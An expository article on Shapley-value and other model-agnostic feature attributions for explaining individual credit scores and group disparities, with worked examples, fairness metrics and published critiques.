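# Shapley values and other model-agnostic attributions for explaining individual scores and group disparities in automated decisions

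## Automated scores, group disparities and what an attribution says

Lenders, employers and public agencies use models to turn a person's record into a score and the score into a decision. A feature attribution divides the score among the items in the record, called *features*, giving each a positive or negative share. Many attribution methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so they work even when the model's internals are secret or too complex to follow. The best known of these methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each feature with the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which features can be added. Analysts apply these methods to one person's score, to a model's behaviour over a population, and to gaps between groups, such as a difference between women's and men's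 average scores.

### From a record to a decision

In an invented example, a loan applicant has spent four years in the current job, reports an income of $42,000, and has two recent credit inquiries and three late payments. The lender's model takes these four features and returns a score of 0.31, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default. A higher score here means a higher predicted risk, whereas a higher FICO score, the familiar American credit score, means a lower one. The lender's cutoff is 0.25, so it refuses the application.

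The cutoff is a separate choice from the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the trade-off it controls: a stricter cutoff excludes more future defaulters but also more people who would have repaid. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) notes that in courts and hospitals, the score often goes to a human expert who makes the decision. An attribution of the score explains neither the choice of cutoff nor the expert's judgment. If the cutoff lies between 0.249 and 0.251, applicants with those scores can have almost identical attributions and opposite decisions.

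A traditional credit scorecard hardly needs an attribution method, because it is a table of points and the score is the sum of the points an applicant receives. Three late payments lower the score by the same number of points for every applicant. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) states more generally that, in a linear model, a single list of coefficients describes how the features relate to the prediction for everyone.

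A boosted-tree model also computes a sum, but it adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each a short chain of yes/no tests ending in a number. If every tree had only one test, an analyst could still group the trees by feature and draw one curve for each feature. This no longer works when trees have two tests. A tree might add risk only when an applicant has more than two late payments *and* has been in the job for less than a year, so the effect of a late payment depends on time in the job. A neural network mixes its features at every layer, and a loan officer could learn nothing from its individual weights.

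The obvious remedy is to change one entry in the record and run the model again. Datta, Sen and Zick tried a version of this in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, using a model that classifies people in US census data as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. They replaced one feature at a time with random values from the data. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single replacement ever changed the classification. For those people, the features mattered in combination. A continuous score would change more often than a yes/no classification, but testing one feature at a time would have the same problem. Shapley values avoid this problem by adding each feature to many different combinations of the others.

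### One person, the whole population, or a gap

Suppose the average score over all the lender's applicants is 0.18. The refused applicant's score is 0.13 above that, and an attribution might divide the 0.13 into +0.10 for late payments, +0.04 for income, +0.02 for credit inquiries and −0.03 for job history. This is a *local* explanation because it concerns a single prediction. In *On Explaining Unfairness*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) consider local explanations crucial for anyone who wants to challenge an individual decision.

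The shares depend on which applicants the lender chooses for comparison. If it chose only approved applicants, there would be more than 0.13 to divide. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method requires choices like this one. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect. The +0.10 for late payments describes how the model's output differs from a reference, so a year of punctual payments would not necessarily lower the score by 0.10.

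A *global* explanation describes how a feature affects scores in general, such as whether predicted risk rises steadily with each late payment or jumps at the third. This interests the bank's own model reviewers much more than it does the refused applicant.

An auditor may instead start with a difference between groups. If women's average score is 0.20 and men's is 0.16, the auditor asks which features account for the 0.04 gap. These can be very different from the features that matter most globally. Late payments may move individual scores more than any other feature and still account for almost none of the gap, because women and men have them equally often. A feature with a modest effect on everybody's score can account for most of the gap if its values differ sharply between women and men.

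### Measuring the gap

The groups in such comparisons are usually defined by a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The common measures of a gap between groups for decisions are all calculated from the same four counts. In the invented figures below, a "positive" is a predicted default, which means a refusal.

| | Group A | Group B |
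|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positives) | 150 | 300 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 50 | 100 |
| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 700 | 400 |
| **All applicants** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate (share who would default) | 20% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |
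| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

(A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate two of the four counts.)

The *demographic parity difference* is the difference in approval rates between the two groups, here 25 percentage points. Analysts also compute it on average scores, before applying any cutoff. American employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under the "80% rule", the protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. If B is the protected group, the ratio is 50/75, or 67%, and the lender would fail the rule.

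The *true positive rate* is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses. The *false positive rate* is the share it refuses among people who would have repaid. *Equalised odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires both rates to match across groups. The lender in the table refuses 75% of would-be defaulters in each group, so its true positive rates match. Its false positive rates differ, because it refuses a third of the people in group B who would have repaid and an eighth of those in group A. Hardt and colleagues count repayment, not default, as the positive outcome, but the requirement is the same either way.

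*Positive predictive value* is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. It is 60% in both groups, so a refusal is equally reliable evidence about an applicant from either. Approvals are less reliable in group B, where 20% of approved applicants default, compared with 6.7% in group A. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the standard name *sufficiency* for the stricter requirement that refusals and approvals both be equally reliable across groups.

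People disagree about which of these a lender should equalise. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by approving the qualified people in one group and an equal proportion of unqualified people in the other. They also object that, when default rates differ between groups, parity rules out a perfect predictor (one that refuses exactly the people who would default), which equalised odds always permits. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks parity suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

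There is no escape in satisfying everyone, because when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, approval rates, error rates and predictive values generally cannot all be equal across groups. Chouldechova derives part of this from an identity that holds within any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and TPR the false and true positive rates. Group A's figures give 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.125, and group B's give 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.333. If PPV and TPR are equal across groups, groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. Suppose the lender cut group B's false positive rate to 12.5% while still catching 75% of its defaulters. It would then refuse 75 creditworthy people in that group instead of 200, and the predictive value of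 a refusal would rise to 80%, against 60% in group A. If the lender instead approved 75% of group B to match group A's approval rate, it could refuse only 250 people. Even if all 250 were future defaulters, it would catch only 62.5% of the group's 400, against 75% in group A.

Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both were right, and more or less had to be, because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. If a score of 0.3 must mean a 30% chance in each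 group, and the average score must match across groups both among people who turn out positive and among those who turn out negative, then either the base rates must be equal or prediction must be perfect. Coming close to meeting these conditions requires coming close to one of those two cases.

### Why leaving out sex or race does not remove a disparity

Two features are *correlated*, in the loose sense used here, when one carries information about the other. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Fragkathoulas and colleagues give postal codes as a possible proxy for race and CV keywords as a possible proxy for gender. Hardt and colleagues call simply withholding the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because a model can often reconstruct the attribute from the other features.

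Scott Lundberg shows the mechanism with simulated loans in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the documentation of SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values. The simulation has 10,000 applicants whose true defaults are unrelated to sex. Lundberg under-recorded women's defaults in the training data and fitted a boosted-tree model on job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The model produced no significant gap between women and men, because none of these four features was noticeably correlated with sex and so the model could not reproduce the difference in the training data. When Lundberg added an invented "brand X purchase score" that was correlated with sex, the model produced a gap, although sex was never an input.

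Real data usually contain features that can act as proxies for a protected attribute such as sex. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) took an income model for the same kind of census data and retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex until its output no longer depended on sex. The demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The new model used marital status and "relationship" (a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife") in place of sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, which correctly described the new model but didn't show whether its results differed by sex.

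Datta and colleagues trained four types of model on the census data, with and without gender as an input. The correlation between gender and the predicted outcome ranged from 0.213 to 0.220 with gender included and from 0.215 to 0.218 without it. Removing gender lowered their measure of disparity between the sexes from 0.377 to 0.312 for one type of model and raised it from 0.302 to 0.377 for another.

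A proxy can still be legitimate. Datta and colleagues imagine a removal firm that hires by the ability to lift heavy weights, which is correlated with gender. Under US discrimination law, the firm might defend using lifting ability as a business necessity, but that defence would not cover hiring by gender itself. A gap in hiring rates looks the same in both cases, which is much of why we want to know which feature the model used.

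### From dividing earnings to dividing a gap

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Statisticians later used it to rank the predictors in a regression. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, adopted it because correlated predictors distort the coefficients and can leave a useful predictor with a negative contribution. Other statisticians had already arrived at the same averaging without recognising it as Shapley's. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to single predictions from any classifier and used random sampling to avoid working through every combination of features. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which fits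 a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs near one record. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods fit one definition, and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the common measure. Work on group disparities began at about the same time. In 2016 Datta and colleagues measured each input's influence on the difference between two groups' classification rates. Cesaro and Cozman (2019), in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, knew of no earlier study that compared measures of fairness with measures of feature importance, and used SHAP to make the comparison on several datasets. In 2020 Begley and colleagues defined Shapley values that add up to the demographic parity difference.

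## How a Shapley value divides one person's score

An invented scoring model has two yes/no features. *L* is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment, and *U* is 1 if card use is high (close to the credit limit). The score is 2*L* + *U* + *LU* points, and more points mean more risk. An applicant with both a late payment and high card use scores 4. The lender compares this applicant with a *reference* record, which has neither and scores 0.

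That leaves four points to divide. The late payment alone adds two and card use alone adds one. The fourth appears only when a person has both, and there is no reason to assign it to one feature over the other. The Shapley value is calculated by switching the features one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in both possible orders, and averaging each feature's effect on the score.

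| Order | Credit to late payment | Credit to card use |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, then card use | 2 (from 0 to 2) | 2 (from 2 to 4) |
| Card use, then late payment | 3 (from 1 to 4) | 1 (from 0 to 1) |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **1.5** |

The fourth point always goes to whichever feature comes last, so over the two orders each feature gets half of it.

### The formula and its axioms

With *K* features there are *K*! orders, which is 24 for four features and about 3.6 million for ten. Many of these repeat the same comparison, because the change from adding a feature depends on which others are already in place and not on the order in which they arrived. The usual formula groups the orders accordingly:

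$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *K* features, and *S* runs over every set of features without feature *i*. The *value function* *v* gives the score when the analyst knows only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions are ½, so the late payment gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(4 − 1) = 2.5, as in the table.

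In this example, an unknown feature takes the reference's value. Lenders often compare an applicant with many people at once, and *v*(*S*) is then an average over those people. Averaging raises a hard question about correlated features, covered in a later section.

Shapley's argument for the formula was that it follows from four conditions, or axioms.

| Axiom | In symbols | For a score |
|---|---|---|
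| Efficiency | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ | The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. |
| Symmetry | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every *S* without *i* and *j*, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ | Two features that change the score equally in every combination get equal shares. |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | If a score is the sum of two models' outputs, a feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. |
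| Null player | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every *S*, then $\phi_i = 0$ | A feature that never changes the score gets nothing. |

The axioms also determine the split in the late-payment example, without averaging over orders. Additivity lets us treat 2*L*, *U* and *LU* as three separate models. In 2*L*, card use is a null player, so efficiency gives both points to the late payment. In *U*, the one point goes to card use for the same reason. In *LU*, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each half a point. The totals are again 2.5 for the late payment and 1.5 for card use. Every value function can be split into simple pieces like these, so only one rule can satisfy all four axioms.

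For a linear model, the formula for a feature's share simplifies to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). If each late payment adds 0.03 to the score, and the applicant has three late payments while the average is one, the share for late payments is 0.06.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a different set of conditions. They keep efficiency, which they call *local accuracy*, and also rely on *consistency*. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. This seems sensible, since it would be hard to trust a method that gave late payments a smaller attribution after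 the lender raised the late-payment term from 2*L* to 3*L*.

Additivity is less obviously desirable. It covers sums of models, but it doesn't help when a lender transforms the score. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more, and an analyst attributes the refusal (1 for refused, 0 for approved) instead of the score. The late payment and high card use cause a refusal only together, so each gets ½. With a cutoff of 1.5 points, the late payment is enough for a refusal but high card use alone is not. The late payment then gets 1 and card use gets 0, although the applicant's score and its attribution have not changed.

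### Computing the values

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires the value function for every set of features, and *K* features have 2<sup>*K*</sup> sets. With a single reference record, the model runs once per set, which is 16 runs for four features, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. Filling in unknown features from 100 people's records multiplies these numbers by 100. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the general problem as NP-hard, so analysts mostly estimate the values.

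*Permutation sampling* is the direct way to do it:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the reference record and switch the features to the applicant's values in that order, running the model after each switch.
3. Credit each change in the score to the feature just switched.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

One hundred orders of twenty features take about 1,900 model runs. The credits within each order add up to the full difference in scores, so efficiency holds however few orders the analyst draws, but the individual shares are less certain. In the late-payment example, an order gives the late payment either 2 or 3 points with equal probability, so the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of orders. It is 0.05 after 100 orders, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000. The analyst can improve the estimates with little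 extra computation by following each order with its reverse. When features interact only in pairs, as in this example, one order and its reverse give the exact answer.

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Describe each set of features by a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the feature has the applicant's value.
2. Find the value function for each row.
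3. Give each row with *s* ones, where *s* is between 1 and *K* − 1, the weight
$$\frac{K-1}{\binom{K}{s}\,s\,(K-s)}$$
4. Fit a linear model to the rows by weighted least squares. Fix its intercept at the reference's score, and require the intercept and coefficients to add up to the applicant's score.

If the analyst uses every row, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the late-payment example, only two rows need fitting, "late payment alone" with a score of 2 and "card use alone" with a score of 1, and both have weight ½. The coefficients must sum to 4, one more than 2 + 1. Least squares adds half of the extra point to each, giving 2.5 for late payment and 1.5 for card use.

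With many features, the analyst fits the regression to a sample of rows. Rows with very few or very many 1s get the most weight. With twenty features, a row with a single 1 has a weight of 0.05, and a row with ten 1s has a weight of about a millionth. Because each model run helps to estimate every feature's share, Lundberg and Lee expected KernelSHAP to need fewer runs than sampling each feature separately. If the features do not interact at all, it needs very few runs. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the estimate is then exact as soon as the sampled rows differ enough to determine the coefficients. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP by default fills in unknown features from a fixed reference set and so ignores their correlation with the known ones.

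*QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested KernelSHAP and permutation-style sampling on text inputs, with 1,000 samples each. KernelSHAP took 3 to 20 seconds per text, and its largest error on a typical text was 10% to 43% of that text's largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. Permutation-style sampling took at most 1.6 seconds, with errors of 16% to 84%. KernelSHAP was more accurate on 61 of 80 texts. Errors of that size could easily reorder the top few features. A credit model with ten features is a much easier case, since it has only 1,024 sets of features and the analyst can run them all.

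Sampled regression is also biased. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that attempts to remove this bias have usually made the estimates much noisier. The paper's method first fits a tree model to the value function, and with enough samples it can beat the previous best method by several orders of magnitude. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that the number of samples KernelSHAP needs for its error to settle into a predictable pattern grows only a little faster than the number of features.

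*TreeSHAP* is the fast method for boosted trees and similar models. It is not model-agnostic, because it uses the structure of the trees. It follows the applicant's branch wherever a tree tests a known feature, and it follows both branches and averages the results where the feature is unknown. It tracks all the sets of features at once as it moves down each tree, then adds up the trees' results, as additivity allows. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than with 2<sup>*K*</sup>. It has no sampling error, but one version can introduce a different error because it weights the two branches by how many training records went down each, which only roughly approximates what the known features imply about the unknown ones.

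Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP package's output with exact Shapley values on small decision trees with six to ten features. The package ranked all the features correctly for only 3.5% of 3,200 records, and for about 70% of the records it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. This is a strict test, because swapping two nearly equal features counts as much as swapping the largest and the smallest. Still, a lender that must list its main reasons for a refusal in order cannot assume that the package's order is correct.

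### Where LIME gives a different answer

LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model. It changes the applicant's record in many random ways, runs the scoring model on each altered record, gives more weight to the records closest to the original, and reports the linear model's coefficients. It usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of features in the explanation small.

LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the records. Suppose it gave the late-payment applicant's own record a weight of 1, the records with one feature changed ½ each, and the record with both changed ¼. Without a penalty term, the fitted coefficients would be 2.67 for the late payment and 1.67 for card use, with an intercept of −0.44. These add up to 3.89, not the applicant's score of 4. If the weights fell faster as more features were changed, the coefficients would approach 3 and 2, the amounts by which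 the score drops when the lender removes only the late payment or only the card use from the applicant's record.

LIME roughly shows what would happen to the score if this applicant were slightly different, while Shapley values divide the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* criticizes LIME's weights because they are a rule of thumb and lead to explanations that violate local accuracy, consistency or both. That criticism is fair if the lender needs shares that add up, but it matters much less to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

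### Credit for features that made no difference

The null-player axiom gives zero to any feature that never changes the value function. *Null importance* (2026) emphasises that the converse does not hold, so a feature with a zero may still matter. A feature that made no difference to this applicant may also get a nonzero share. Huang and Marques-Silva use such examples to argue against Shapley values.

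A set of an applicant's features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is *irrelevant*.

One of their models has three yes/no features and can be put in credit terms. A lender refuses existing customers who have a late payment and new customers who have high card use. It approves an existing customer with no late payment and high card use. Being an existing customer with no late payment guarantees approval, so this applicant's card use is irrelevant. But card use still gets a nonzero Shapley value. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender refuses half of them. The Shapley values that account for the difference between this average of 0.5 and the applicant's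 score of 0 are −0.25 for being an existing customer, −0.375 for having no late payment and +0.125 for high card use.

If this customer instead has a late payment, the lender refuses. Customer status is relevant because it and the late payment together guarantee the refusal, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning that the applicant is an existing customer raises the average refusal rate by 25 percentage points when we know only about the late payment, and lowers it by the same amount when we know only about card use, so the two changes cancel.

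An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. In one four-feature example, the model outputs 1 unless feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features differs from the applicant's. The applicant's output is 1, and the applicant's values for the other three features guarantee it, whatever the value of feature 1. Those three features get 0.120 each, while the irrelevant feature 1 gets −0.172.

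Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 yes/no models with four yes/no features. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value for at least one possible applicant. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the model's sixteen possible applicants. Across all combinations of model and applicant, this happens about one time in ten. Most of these models look nothing like a credit model. However, in decision trees they trained on six benchmark datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of records. None of those trees gave a relevant feature a value of exactly zero.

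Later work showed that the problem is not limited to a few special cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that models with this problem exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model whose output is smooth enough to rule out yes/no classification as the cause.

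The arithmetic is right, so the disagreement is about what the numbers are for. The +0.125 for card use comes entirely from the orders in which customer status is still unknown when card use is added. High card use then makes a refusal more likely, because the applicant might be a new customer. A Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge, while relevance depends only on what guarantees the final output. If the reference contained only existing customers, card use would get exactly zero. On this view, the two measures measure different things, so their different results don't show that either is wrong.

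I don't think that answers the objection, because a customer who reads that high card use counted against the application will reasonably conclude that the lender looked at it, when in this model the lender did not. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, interprets the result as a violation of a stronger null axiom, which requires a value of zero for any feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The critics themselves argued in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that the problem arises because the average includes sets of features that should not count.

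Since then the critics have moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the averaging but changes the value function. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient for the output and 0 if they are not. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, but the values no longer divide the score. In the late-payment example, only the two features together guarantee a score of 4, so each gets ½, even though the late payment has the larger effect.

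Létoffé and colleagues compared this method's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the top features, the average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census income data and 0 on images of handwritten digits. These figures are more mixed than their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation. For complicated models, their software checks sufficiency only against a sample of records, so its guarantee covers only that sample.

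### What an attribution leaves open about nearby scores

Increasing a feature that has a positive share does not always raise the score, even if the feature is perfectly relevant. The two models below use only the number of late payments, and the reference population has equal numbers of people with 0, 2, 3 and 4 late payments.

| Late payments | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
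| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under both models, an applicant with three late payments scores 0.30 and the attribution is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. But one more late payment would raise the score under model A and cut it by two thirds under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that is *complete* and *linear* has this problem. Complete is another name for efficient. Linear means that, when the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values satisfy both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that follows the score along a straight path from the reference to the applicant.

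Their proof generalises the table. For any pattern of scores near the applicant as one feature varies, and any attribution for that feature, some model has both, because its scores further away can take whatever values produce the required average. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether the score near the applicant rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem states that a test's rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The result requires some of the reference population to lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and a family of models flexible enough to behave differently there, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models.

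This is a worst case over all the models in the family, and the problem may be milder in trained models. But Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that it is not confined to contrived models. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the direction of the score at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including credit applications, and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's outputs near the applicant, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but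 no method worked well on the images.

One reply is that Shapley values were never meant to have the property the theorem tests for. They give each feature's share of the distance from a reference, and people who want a slope should compute one. I find this mostly convincing as a defence of the mathematics, though it implies that a common way of reading the numbers is wrong. The theorem is also limited to the attribution for a single record. Under model A, applicants with 2, 3 and 4 late payments get attributions of −0.10, +0.10 and +0.15. Under model B they get +0.15, +0.10 and −0.10. An auditor who has all three attributions can tell the models apart, but a refused applicant who receives only one explanation cannot.

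The more general replies are about standards of proof. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts criticisms of this sort as guidance for research but resists "explainability perfectionism", the idea that nobody should rely on a method until its target is perfectly defined. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) raises the opposite worry, that the guarantees hold for simple models, which people could understand anyway, but not for complicated ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms are too limiting and proves that methods satisfying them tend to produce similar attributions. If so, switching from one such method to another is unlikely to help much.

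Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model with a suitably smooth output responds to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of catching a real response. Many questions about a single loan take far fewer runs. To learn what the score would have been with two late payments instead of three, the lender changes that entry and runs the model once.

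## Choosing the comparison when giving reasons for a refusal

A refused applicant may ask why their score is so high, and the answer depends on what the score is compared with. The invented model from the previous section gives 2*L* + *U* + *LU* points, where *L* is 1 for a recent late payment and *U* is 1 for high card use. If the lender refuses anyone with more than 2.5 points, it refuses applicants with both problems, who score 4, and approves everyone else. Approved applicants have only a late payment, only high card use, or neither, and any of these three kinds can serve as the reference for a refused applicant.

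| Reference | Reference's score | Points to divide | Late payment | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| High card use only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Late payment only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The applicant and the model are the same in all three rows, but the late payment is the main reason in the first two and card use is the only reason in the third.

A feature gets a share of zero whenever the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, because switching it changes nothing. The choice of reference therefore determines which features can be reasons. If a lender compared applicants only with people from the same postcode, it would never report postcode as a reason, however heavily the model relied on it.

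Averaging over many references still requires choosing which ones to include. Suppose some references have neither problem and the rest have only a late payment. Card use becomes the main reason once more than a third of all the references have the late payment.

Both kinds of reference have merit. The record with neither problem shows what a good applicant looks like. The record with only a late payment has the approved score closest to the cutoff, and it shows what separates this applicant from approval if the late payment can't be undone.

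### Baseline Shapley

The table uses *baseline Shapley*, a version of the Shapley value that takes the value of every unknown feature from a single reference record. Nair, Feng and colleagues, who all worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposed it for explaining refusals (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022).

The reference affects a feature's share in two ways, which are easiest to see when a model has only two features and they interact. If the score is $b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$, the share of feature 1 is

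$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\left[b_1 + b_{12}\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}\right]$$

Here *x* is the applicant's record and *r* is the reference record. The first factor is the difference between the two records in feature 1. The second is the effect of one unit of feature 1 on the score, measured with feature 2 halfway between the applicant's value and the reference's. The late payment's share therefore depends on the reference's card use, and it rises from 2.5 to 3 when that card use is high.

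The method works with any approved record, and Nair and colleagues discuss several. Lenders commonly choose a record with the best or nearly the best value for every feature. Nair and colleagues consider the median or some other percentile more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest record that the model would approve, which shows the applicant the smallest change that would have been enough. However, the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and every applicant would have a different reference, which could be hard to explain to customers. A lender could also look for the closest approved record that differs only in features the applicant can readily change. If that record differs in a single feature, that feature gets the whole gap and no Shapley calculation is needed.

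Their worked example has 50,000 simulated credit card customers and ten features. The distribution of each feature comes from credit bureau data, but the defaults and the correlations between features are simulated. A neural network predicts default within 18 months, constrained so that, for example, having more overdue accounts cannot lower the predicted risk. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. The reference is a composite record with the 75th-percentile value of every feature, and its predicted probability is 0.016.

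The two refused applicants have predicted probabilities of 0.294 and 0.858. The attribution divides the difference between applicant and reference in *log odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because analysts usually fit credit models on that scale. The difference is 3.24 for the first applicant and 5.91 for the second. Several of the ten features measure nearly the same thing, so Nair and colleagues calculated the shares again with the features combined into five groups. All the features in a group switch together from the reference's values to the applicant's. The table gives each share as a percentage of the total difference.

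| Features | First applicant, separately | First applicant, grouped | Second applicant, separately | Second applicant, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.5 | 59.4 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Inquiries: all, 12 months; card, 24 months | 31.2; 5.7 | 36.2 | 0; 0 | 0 |
| Past-due debt: accounts, 12 months; accounts, 6 months; amount | 0; 0; 0 | 0 | 31.3; 16.6; 28.9 | 75.7 |
| Balances: cards; total | 3.5; −0.2 | 3.9 | 0.5; −3.4 | −5.5 |
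| Heavy use of credit limits: all accounts; cards | 0.0; 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0; −0.4 | −0.3 |

Grouping makes little difference for the first applicant, since a short credit history comes first and inquiries second either way. It matters more for the second applicant. Without grouping, the four largest shares belong to overdue accounts over 12 months, the amount overdue, credit history and overdue accounts over six months, so a notice listing them would repeat past-due debt three times. With grouping, the notice would give two distinct reasons, past-due debt and a short credit history.

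A group's share can differ from the sum of its members' shares. The shares for the three measures of past-due debt total 76.8% when computed separately, but their share as a group is 75.7%, and the share for credit history rises from 26.5% to 30.2%. When features interact, switching several of them together changes which mixed records the model scores. Without grouping, those records include impossible combinations, such as four overdue accounts with no overdue balance.

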